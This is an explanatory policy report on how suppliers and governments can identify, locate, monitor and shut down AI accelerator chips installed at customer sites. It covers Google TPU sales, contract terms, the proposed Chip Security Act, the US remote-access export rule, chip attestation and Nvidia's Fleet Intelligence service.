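# Verification and shutdown of AI chips at customer sites

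## AI chips outside the provider's own data centres

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia makes for data centres and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. Many companies rent these chips, which stay in a cloud operator's building, and send work to them over a network. Others buy the chips and install them in their own buildings, where they control the electricity, the network connection and physical access. Anyone else with an interest in those chips, such as a seller with a contract to enforce or a government with export rules, can then rely only on the powers it has kept.

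Google began making this second kind of sale in 2026. Its cloud customers had been able to use TPUs since 2018, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that the first TPUs went to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, Network World reported. She expected the vast majority of the revenue from the existing sales agreements to come in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*, so most of the hardware has probably yet to arrive. The number of buyers with TPUs on site is unknown. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, but that number includes companies that only rent.

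A typical sale of Google's AI chips includes hardware, software, installation, support and an extended warranty, according to the notes to Alphabet's second-quarter accounts (Alphabet, 2026). Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, adds compilers (the programs that translate a customer's code into instructions for the chip) and optical networking, as reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Alphabet generally books the revenue for hardware and software when "control" of the hardware passes to the customer. In accounting, control means roughly that the buyer decides how to use the machine and takes the benefit from it, so a transfer of control doesn't show whether Google can still access the machine by technical means.

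Most of the terms that would settle this are not public. Ashkenazi neither named the customers nor described the commercial arrangements. Alphabet's note on revenue mentions no right to monitor the machines, forbid the buyer from moving them or shut them down. The contracts may contain such rights, but an outsider cannot tell. Even the location of a prominent customer's chips can be unclear. Meta runs AI models in production on TPUs, but despite its headline, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* states just below it that nobody has established where those chips are.

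### What a cloud operator can do in its own building

A cloud customer first opens an account, which links a name and a means of payment to the customer's later use of the service. When the customer requests chips, the operator's software assigns them on host computers that the operator owns. A host computer is a server that the accelerators plug into. It loads their programs, feeds them data and can reset them. The same software records when the job began, how many chips it used and when it released them, because the operator needs this information for billing. Alphabet books its consumption-based cloud revenue according to the quantity of services the customer has used, so it has to measure that use.

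To stop a customer's use of the chips, the operator can first withdraw the account's credentials so that no new jobs start. It can then halt running jobs from the host computers and give the chips to someone else. If that fails, a technician can cut power to the rack. The contract may restrict when the operator can take these steps, but none of them requires the customer's help.

The operator has more control over the chips than knowledge of who uses them and for what. The name on the account may belong to a shell company, which anyone can typically set up online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The customer may also rent the capacity onward to people unknown to the operator. Counting chip-hours doesn't show whether the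 chips are running a weather model or a model that writes malware.

In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system for government agencies and regulated companies. Anews reports that it isolates data and model parameters in hardware while the chip is processing them. If that isolation holds against the operator as well as against other customers, the operator learns less about the computation than before, though it can still cut the power.

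### Who the outside party is

"Provider" can refer to companies with quite different powers, so a claim such as "the provider can switch it off" is of little use unless readers know which company it refers to.

A chip designer controls its chips mainly through firmware, the low-level software that runs before any other program and sets such things as clock speed and power limits. Designers of data-centre chips sign each approved version with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before it loads the code. The part of the chip that does this check is called the root of trust. It also holds the chip's own secret key, and every other security claim about the chip depends on the root of trust. One example is the Secure Enclave in Apple's iPhones, which CNAS describes as allowing only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run on the phone.

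A server maker buys accelerators, builds them into complete machines with a host computer, and services those machines under warranty. It knows the address to which it first ships each one. It may also sign the firmware of the circuit board around the chip, which is separate from the chip's own firmware. A cloud operator keeps customer accounts and meters usage, but only for machines it runs itself.

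Governments ordinarily have no technical access to the chip and work through law instead. They can refuse an export licence, send inspectors, or order one of the companies to act. CNAS wrote in December 2024 that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department had a reliable way to find out who holds an AI chip after export.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs the TPU, sells the complete system and runs a cloud. Its newer sales channels divide the roles between companies. Google's joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone offers the data-centre capacity, operations and networking, while Google supplies TPUs, software and services, according to eWeek's *Google, Blackstone Plan $5B TPU Cloud Venture for AI Compute*. Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI will also offer TPU systems, Haranas reports.

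The AI company Anthropic buys TPU systems for deployment outside Google's cloud, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. It gets some of its TPUs with the help of Fluidstack, a data-centre startup. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that Google guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt for those deployments. These guarantees give Google a strong financial interest in the buildings but do not by themselves give it access to them, and whether Google has access is not public.

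A TPU run by the Blackstone venture is therefore in "the provider's own cloud" if the provider is the venture, but outside it if the provider is Google. The venture can suspend the account of a company that rents from it. Google designed the chip but does not operate the data centre, so it would presumably have to ask the venture to do this.

### The four arrangements

What an outside party can do depends on who controls the power supply, the network, the host computer, the keys that sign the chip's firmware, and physical access to the machine. Control of these passes to other parties in stages as a chip moves further from the company that supplied it.

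**The provider's own cloud.** "Provider" here means the cloud operator, which controls the power, the network, the host computer and physical access to the chips. The chip designer holds the firmware signing keys. Google is both operator and designer for the TPUs in its cloud, but a neocloud, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI computing capacity, usually does not design its own chips. A neocloud with Nvidia GPUs can cut the power to any of them but cannot sign firmware for them.

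**Provider-operated racks** sit in a customer's building, but the cloud operator owns them and runs them remotely. The customer supplies the floor space, electricity and network connection. Amazon sells such racks as Outposts. The operator can meter use and suspend an account much as it does in its own data centres, because it still controls the host computers. But the customer can unplug the network connection and refuse entry to the operator's technicians. What the racks do once disconnected depends on how the operator designed them.

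When a customer buys AI chips and connects them to a network, it owns the machines and runs the host computers. Here, the provider is the chip designer or server maker, which cannot cut off the customer by suspending an account. The provider learns how the chips are used only through software the customer agrees to run, such as Nvidia's monitoring service Fleet Intelligence, or from what the customer tells the provider's support staff. The customer can block the software's reports at its firewall and, because it controls the host computers, can try to falsify them.

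A customer with AI chips at its own site has physical access to them for as long as it likes. CNAS warns that commercial security mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with such access.

**Purchased air-gapped hardware.** An air-gapped site has no network connection to the outside. The customer holds everything it held in the previous case, and the seller loses its last remote channel, so it can no longer receive reports or send commands. The customer decides whether to accept new firmware, which must be brought in on a storage device. An outside party can rely only on what the designer built into the chip before delivery and what people may inspect in person.

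Google's sales to customer sites appear to be of one of the last two kinds, because Alphabet records the hardware as sold and passes control of it to the buyer. Google's staff probably enter the building or connect to the network from time to time to provide the installation and support that come with the system. Google has not disclosed whether the terms require the systems to stay connected between those occasions.

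| Point of control | Provider's own cloud | Provider-operated racks at a customer site | Purchased, connected | Purchased, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Cloud operator | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Network | Cloud operator | Customer holds the outside line; operator manages the racks over it | Customer | Customer; no outside line |
| Host computer | Cloud operator | Cloud operator | Customer | Customer |
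| Firmware signing keys | Chip designer | Chip designer | Chip designer | Chip designer |
| Physical access | Cloud operator | Customer holds the doors; operator's technicians enter by agreement | Customer | Customer |

Only the signing keys stay with the chip's designer throughout. This makes them attractive as a control that survives a sale, and most proposals for governing chips through their hardware depend on them in some way. On chips sold today, the designer can refuse to sign new firmware and can withhold future improvements and security fixes. However, firmware already on the chip keeps running, and at a purchased site the customer decides whether to install a new version. The designer can use the key to stop a chip only if it built the chip, before the sale, to need a new signature from time to time.

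### The four questions

An outside party that wants to supervise chips at a customer site has to find out which chip it is dealing with, where the chip is, what the chip is doing, and whether anyone can stop it. The order matters because a location is useless if it might belong to a different chip, and a record of use means little if half of the chips have been moved elsewhere. An operator rarely has to ask the first two questions about chips in its own cloud, because its staff installed them.

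An outside party can identify a chip through attestation. The chip uses its secret key to sign a statement of its identity and of the firmware and settings it is running, and the outside party checks the signature. This is better evidence than a serial number on a label, which can come off. According to CNAS, Google already uses a similar hardware mechanism to verify remotely that the chips in its own data centres have not been compromised. At a customer site, the same check has to go through the customer's host computer and network.

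A correct record of a chip's location can go out of date within a week. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The inspectors would have found real chips at the declared address. One visit therefore cannot rule out diversion, which is the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a place or user not permitted to have it.

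Telemetry is the easiest evidence to get of what a chip is doing. It consists of measurements a machine reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and how busy the processor is. A rack that draws close to its full power all night is almost certainly computing, but telemetry does not show what it computed or for whom. An outside party would need much closer access to the work itself to learn that, and the customer may have good commercial reasons to refuse.

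Whether a chip at a customer site can be stopped depends heavily on what happens when contact is lost. A fail-open control leaves the chip running, while a fail-closed control stops it.

Remote account suspension is fail-open if the machine keeps running without a network connection, because a customer can avoid the suspension by disconnecting it. The offline licence that CNAS lists among its proposals is fail-closed. It authorises a set number of operations, after which the chip slows down or turns off until it receives a new licence.

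A fail-open control lets the chip keep running when contact is lost, so the supervisor loses control of it as soon as the customer stops cooperating. A fail-closed control stops the chip instead, which can idle an honest customer's machines when a broken cable or an invoice dispute delays renewal. An air-gapped site has no contact from the first day, so a fail-open control that works by remote command does nothing there.

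## Rights of inspection and shutdown to settle before delivery

Before an AI chip ships, the supplier can refuse to deliver it unless the customer accepts its terms. The supplier is whichever company signs the contract with the customer, whether a chip designer such as Google, a server maker or a reseller. After delivery, the supplier needs the customer's consent or a court order to enter the building or connect to the machine. A lawsuit can take years, the court must have jurisdiction over the customer or the building, and the customer may move the chips in the meantime.

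Governments also have few options after delivery. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. In November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, according to the news site Infobae. Even if the suspicions are correct, the listing only obstructs new shipments and does not recover or switch off chips the company already has.

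The designer has to build technical controls into the chips before the sale, and the supplier should also get the customer's agreement to them by then. A contractual right to shut down chips is of little use without a technical means of doing it, and a supplier that shuts them down without that right may owe the customer damages.

### Terms for the contract

Most contracts for large AI chip orders are private, but the terms a supplier would need are fairly easy to work out, and a few have counterparts in US export rules.

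The contract should name the building where the chips will be kept and list their serial numbers. Otherwise, a supplier that finds a chip elsewhere can't easily show that the customer broke the contract. Export licences provide a model, because the applicant states where the chips are going and who will use them.

A customer that wants to move chips should have to give notice early enough for the supplier to check them before they leave and after they arrive. The same rule should apply to repairs and disposal, because data centres routinely replace failed parts, and a customer that wants to divert a chip can claim to have sent it for repair or scrapped it.

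Contractual limits on resale bind only the customer that signed them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product, whatever the contract says about resale. A chip designer can therefore sue its customer for breaking the contract but can't use its patents against the next owner. The designer can require the customer to impose the same terms on any later buyer, but this protection gets weaker with each sale. Renting out the chips' capacity needs a separate clause, because the customer can do it without moving or reselling the chips.

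Consent to monitoring software should cover what the software reports, how often and to whom. Nvidia now requires neocloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. The contract also has to cover missing reports. A supplier can't tell remotely whether a network fault or a deliberate block stopped the reports, so it would want the right to inspect after, say, ten days without one, whatever the cause.

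The length of notice is probably the most important detail of an audit. The smuggler in Malaysia who installed 2,400 chips to fool inspectors needed time, and a customer with three weeks' warning could borrow chips to fill empty racks. Customers have good reasons to resist surprise visits, such as confidential work and safety rules, but they could let inspectors count the chips and check each chip's identity without seeing what it is computing. The parties should also agree on who pays and whether inspectors may open a rack.

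The last item to settle is what the supplier may do if the customer breaches the contract. Courts ordinarily award damages, which don't recover a diverted chip. The supplier can also reserve the right to withhold support, cancel undelivered orders, buy the chips back or shut them down. The threat of cancelled orders deters a company that expects to buy again, but not a shell company set up for a single purchase.

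The right to shut down chips needs the most careful drafting because a mistake could idle a hospital's or a bank's computers. The parties should agree in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown, how long the customer has to respond, and which court or arbitrator settles disputes.

### Sale and lease

After an outright sale, the supplier has little beyond these terms to rely on. Even if the contract says the supplier keeps title (legal ownership) after delivery, the supplier has only a security interest under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model commercial law that nearly all US states have adopted. A security interest is a claim on the goods to secure what the buyer owes, like a lender's claim on a car, and it ends once the buyer has met its obligations.

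A supplier that leases the chips still owns them. The customer has no right to sell them, must return them at the end of the term and can lose them earlier if it breaks the lease. After a default, the Code lets the lessor take back the goods, or disable business equipment where it stands, without going to court, as long as it does not breach the peace. Forcing a way past a data centre's guards would clearly breach the peace. A remote shutdown avoids that confrontation, so a lessor with the technical means and a clear clause in the lease is in a better position than a seller that has been paid in full. It is less certain how far courts would extend the rule to the remote shutdown of a whole data centre, and foreign law may differ.

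The parties can't get this result by calling a sale a lease. If the customer cannot cancel and the term covers the goods' remaining economic life, the Code treats the deal as a sale on credit. AI chips have short economic lives, so the supplier would have to offer fairly short leases and take back used hardware. Leasing would tie up the supplier's capital and leave it with the risk that the returned chips are worth little. Google appears to sell, not lease, the TPUs it delivers to customer sites.

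### What the Chip Security Act would require

US law may soon fill some of the gaps that contracts leave, though only for chips abroad. The proposed Chip Security Act would make exporters verify that AI chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations. One of its sponsors, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga (2026), offered a full version on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

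Huizenga's text applies to chips exported from the United States or moved between or within foreign countries. It exempts products not designed or marketed for AI data centres, and it places no duties on a manufacturer that only fabricates chips to another company's design. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), identifies the products by the Commerce Department's export control numbers, listing 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, and 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and other products. Huizenga's text does not cover chips in the United States. If Google sells TPUs to a company with a data centre in Texas, the Act gives nobody a way to check on them, and Google has to rely on its contract.

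The bill calls the accepted methods "chip security mechanisms", but they need not be on the chip. One is a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. Another is a periodic statement, or "attestation", by a company rather than a chip that all the chips are accounted for. The attestation may come from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. This is allowed only if the US company or its subsidiaries keep continuous and secure control over the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal.

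An American cloud company that runs its own racks in a customer's building abroad might meet this condition. A supplier that has sold its chips to a foreign buyer would not, because the buyer operates the chips.

The third method is ping-based location verification, which calculates a chip's maximum distance from a trusted server by timing the chip's signed reply. Industry groups dispute whether it is ready. The 2025 draft also lets Commerce accept other methods that establish a chip's location with "significant confidence".

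Pings can't reach an air-gapped site. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, points out that such a site could comply through audits or company statements. If a foreign company owns and runs the site, audits are likely to be the only option left. US law alone can't give auditors access to a building in another country, so the exporter would still need an audit clause in its contract.

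Huizenga's text sets these deadlines for the Commerce Department:

| Time after enactment | What Commerce has to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin to assess possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess and report on possible improvements |

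If the president signed this version at the end of December 2026, the requirement would have to be in place by the end of 2027. The original deadline, in the 2025 draft, was 180 days. The first requirement may use only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, so exporters wouldn't have to wait for, or pay for, techniques still in development. Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and companies. It also has to explain how its rules would work in countries whose privacy or data-localisation laws restrict what data a company may send abroad. Any contract clause on monitoring software raises the same problem.

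The duty to report diversion has changed between drafts. In the 2025 version, Commerce must require licence holders to report promptly any credible information that a chip is at the wrong location, has reached the wrong user or has been tampered with. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce "may" include a reporting duty in its final rule, but could choose not to. If it did include one, the trigger would be wider, since a company would have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the bill would require chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion, which is firmer than Huizenga's wording.

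Commerce could also verify for itself who owns exported chips and where they are, and keep a record of each chip's location and user. For that record, it could demand information from anyone involved in designing, manufacturing, selling, physically securing or distributing the chips. Under the 2025 draft, it could demand this information only from licence holders.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the version that the House committee approved, projects that Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress. With so few people, Commerce would presumably leave most site checks to exporters.

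The later assessments would cover ways to stop owners from tampering with or disabling the mechanisms, and any other method of preventing unauthorised use that Commerce thinks appropriate. For each method, officials must examine the cost, the effect on the chip's performance and the new security weaknesses it might introduce. They must also estimate what it would cost to defeat the method at scale. That estimate would be useful because a smuggler can spread the cost of one successful attack over thousands of chips.

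Under Huizenga's text, Commerce may require improved mechanisms within two years of completing an assessment, while under the 2025 draft it "shall" require those it finds appropriate. The 2025 draft also mentions methods to verify workloads and to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. Huizenga's text mentions neither.

Commerce could waive any of the requirements if it found, among other things, that the mechanisms unduly burdened US competitiveness. It would have to notify Congress at least 30 days beforehand and support the decision with quantitative analysis.

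### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

A kill switch lets an outside party disable a chip by sending it a command. Geofencing makes a chip stop working, or work less well, outside a permitted area. Huizenga's text states that it does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as kill switches and geofencing. It also does not direct Commerce to require anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

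The bill's wording limits how officials and courts may read Commerce's instructions under the Act. It doesn't prohibit anyone from making or selling a chip with a kill switch, so a supplier and a customer could still agree on one in their contract. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore goes too far in claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". A neighbouring clause preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws.

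An exporter could therefore comply fully with the Act without being able to stop any chips. If an audit found that 500 chips had disappeared, the exporter might have to report this, and Commerce could investigate and impose penalties, but the chips would keep running. An expiring licence would presumably fall under the same clause as a kill switch, because its expiry also hinders the chip's functionality.

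### From introduction to the final defence bill

Members of the House introduced the bill as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Later that year, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) would have attached it to an earlier defence bill, but it did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026.

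Supporters of the Chip Security Act then turned to the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. Eastland notes that Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance than one on its own. By July the act was due to enter the Senate's defence bill through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the defence bill's leaders agree on, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the Senate version included the act by November. The Trump administration had not endorsed it. Lawmakers from both parties pressed harder for it that month as Nvidia's connections with Megaspeed came under scrutiny.

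On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland's unnamed sources describe him as the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed. At that point the negotiators had not released the bill's text and neither chamber had voted on it.

It is therefore unconfirmed whether the clause on kill switches survived. Eastland's sources say that the Act and two other chip bills underwent "minimal changes", so the clause probably did survive. But Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating revised wording in November, and the negotiators may have worked from the Senate's text rather than Huizenga's. The deadlines and the optional reporting duty could also have changed. If the defence bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act.

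### The rule on remote access

A forbidden user, such as a company in Beijing, can rent a chip over the internet while the chip stays at its approved address, so an audit that counts chips would find nothing wrong. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with this case. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

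Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. To apply that exemption, someone has to establish that the chips are running a recommender system.

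"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. An operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads over a network.

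The rule also applies to chips that an exporter delivered long ago. If a data centre later starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder took no part in the original sale, so the rule covers buyers that a contractual limit on resale would not. Data centres that provided such access before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

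The rule gives suppliers some duties that resemble contract terms. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter shipping without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need one. The exporter must also tell the recipient to follow Commerce's guidance on checking customers. Commerce expects the exporter to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter that gets no such information is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

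That gives a supplier a good reason to demand customer records and to refuse to ship without them. After delivery, the notice to the recipient doesn't entitle the supplier to see later customer lists or inspect the machines, and the rule doesn't stop the chips if their use changes. A supplier that wants to know who is using the chips a year later has to include a right to that information in the contract.

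Exports of advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a licence because the US Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are made, which Katten describes as monthly.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same office previously advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the operator ships nothing to the user. The office had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that would give Commerce authority over such rentals, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. A data centre could cite both facts in contesting the rule. Commerce is accepting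 comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule afterwards.

### Representative Foster's operating licences

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, has announced a bill for 2027 that goes further, Infobae reports. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This licence would be in addition to the permission that export law requires exporters to get before sending a chip abroad.

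A chip without a valid licence would presumably not work, and Huizenga's text keeps that kind of hindrance out of the Chip Security Act's requirements. That clause governs only its own Act, so it would not prevent Congress from passing Foster's bill. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which may help Foster get a hearing. He has not introduced the bill yet, and several basic points are unclear, including who would issue the licences and whether chips already at customer sites would need them. It is also unclear how a check "before connecting" would apply at air-gapped sites, where chips never connect to an outside network.

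## Identifying the chips and collecting usage data

A supplier whose contract lists the serial numbers of 1,000 AI chips still has to check that those chips exist and are the ones in use. A server's owner can make it report any serial number, so the supplier needs attestation, in which each chip provides a signed statement of its identity. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses attestation on newer Nvidia chips.

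### How attestation works

Attestation is an exchange of messages between a chip and a verifier, the party checking the chip. At a customer site, the customer's host computer carries the messages.

The verifier begins by sending a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the chip has to include in its answer. Otherwise the customer could record a valid answer, sell the chip and replay the recording at every later check.

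The chip then measures its firmware and settings. A measurement here is a hash, a short string of digits that the chip calculates from the firmware's code. Changing a single character of the code changes the hash. The settings can include whether a debugging mode is on.

Next, the chip signs the nonce and the measurements together, using a secret key that it has had since it was made and that is supposed never to leave it. The host computer can read, delay or discard the signed message, but any change to the message makes the signature invalid.

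The verifier checks that the answer contains the right nonce and a valid signature. The verifier then follows a chain of certificates to find out whose signature it is. The chip's certificate links the chip to a public key, the counterpart of its secret key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. The manufacturer has signed this certificate, usually through one or more intermediate certificates that lead back to its published root certificate, and a counterfeit chip has no such chain.

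Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved firmware should produce. A mismatch means the chip is running something other than approved firmware.

Nvidia's version follows this pattern. According to its general-release announcement for Fleet Intelligence, software on the host collects the signed measurements, or "evidence", and sends them to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS compares them with Reference Integrity Manifests, which are files Nvidia generates when it builds each version of the VBIOS, the chip's start-up firmware. NRAS then returns a pass or a fail.

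Nvidia therefore supplies the chip, the certificates, the reference values and the verification result. Using another company's verifier doesn't necessarily remove this dependence. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, checks the protected environment on an Intel processor but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, NRAS. It then checks the signature on Nvidia's result and includes that result in its own. If NRAS is unavailable, Trust Authority issues no result. A government could compare the evidence with the reference values on its own computers, but it would still need Nvidia to supply those values and the certificates.

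### What a pass proves

Passing the check is good evidence that a genuine chip responded after the verifier sent the nonce, and that its firmware matched an approved version. If the verifier also ties each certificate to a serial number in the contract, one chip can't be counted as two. These conclusions assume that nobody has extracted the chip's key or otherwise broken the attestation, which an owner with physical access has plenty of time to attempt.

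Passing the check doesn't show where the chip is. A server at the approved address could forward the nonce over the internet to a chip in another country and send back a valid answer. The verifier can limit this by timing the reply, since a signal takes longer to travel farther.

A pass also does not identify the user or the purpose. The firmware is the same whether a hospital is analysing scans or a tenant three contracts removed from the buyer is training a language model. The owner can rent the chip to someone new every hour without changing any of the measurements.

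Attestation also covers only the chips that respond. If a customer bought 1,000 chips and connects 900 of them to the verifier, all 900 can pass. Detecting that 100 are missing requires comparing the results with the supplier's delivery records.

A failed attestation check may mean that someone has tampered with the firmware, or only that the verifier has no reference value for the firmware version on the chip. A check can also go wrong before it produces a result. Nvidia has added a separate error message for when a protocol that attestation needs is unavailable. A supplier that treated every unsuccessful check as a breach of contract would soon accuse honest customers.

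### What Fleet Intelligence does

Fleet Intelligence consists of a small program on the customer's host computer, called the agent, and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer installs the agent, gets an enrolment token (a reusable code that expires) from its Nvidia account and enters a command to connect the machine. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the machine should then appear on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.

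Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can see what data it sends out. According to Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026), the description that comes with the code, the agent uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and 1% of the processor's time. By default, it exports data every minute, updates its inventory of the machine every hour and runs attestation every 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. Customers can also request an integrity check at any time.

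Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data item by item. The main kinds are these:

| Kind of data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Chip identity | Model, serial number, unique identifier, firmware version |
| Host computer | Name, public and private network addresses, operating system, time of last start |
| Activity | Utilisation, memory in use, share of time the tensor cores are busy |
| Power and heat | Current power draw, total energy since the driver last loaded, temperatures |
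| Traffic | Bytes moving between chip and host, and between chips |
| Faults | Memory errors, driver errors, failed links |

Tensor cores multiply matrices, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model, so their activity is a better sign of AI work than general utilisation. The agent separates integer, half-precision and double-precision work on these cores. Half precision is common in AI, while double precision is more typical of scientific simulation, so a supervisor could reasonably guess the kind of computation. But none of the listed fields identifies the job, the person who started it or the AI model.

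The service also has fields for location, which rely partly on information from the customer. Nvidia gets the name of a machine's "compute zone" (a data centre or region) from the agent, so a customer that labels its machines "Singapore" will presumably see them listed under Singapore. The public network address also gives some indication of location, but the customer can route its traffic through another country.

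Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request the inventory as a PDF report with Nvidia's digital signature, according to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. The signature lets an auditor confirm that the report came from Nvidia's service and hasn't been edited since. It doesn't prove that the contents are true, because the host computer could have sent Nvidia false readings.

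The customer also decides how long the service keeps the data. The default is 365 days, so an investigator looking into events from two years ago may find nothing unless the contract requires a longer period.

### Which chips can attest

At its general release, Fleet Intelligence supported three generations of data-centre chips: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, from oldest to newest. Version 1.4 added the older A100, as well as the L40 and L40S. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, confirms that Hopper chips run the agent without attestation.

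Hopper chips can sign measurements, but Blackwell chips have more security features for attestation, an Nvidia official told Reuters in a report carried by The Standard. The official said in December 2025 that Nvidia was looking at options for older chips. A year later, Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from the older chips but no signed measurements.

This leaves out many of the chips that smugglers have already moved. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which traced $13.4 million worth of GPUs through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Fleet Intelligence cannot attest any of these GPUs, which were A100s, H100s (Hopper chips) and models based on the AD102, from the same generation as the L40.

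### From an optional tool to a requirement

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip was in and had demonstrated it privately. US lawmakers were pressing Nvidia for a way to catch smugglers, while China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about possible backdoors in its chips.

Nvidia then presented the software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for data-centre operators who wanted to save energy and find failing parts. It said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service was to be read-only, so it could collect data but not change a chip's configuration or operation.

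Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates the technical announcement to 11 May. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN had tested the service before its release. The service is free, and its agent is still read-only.

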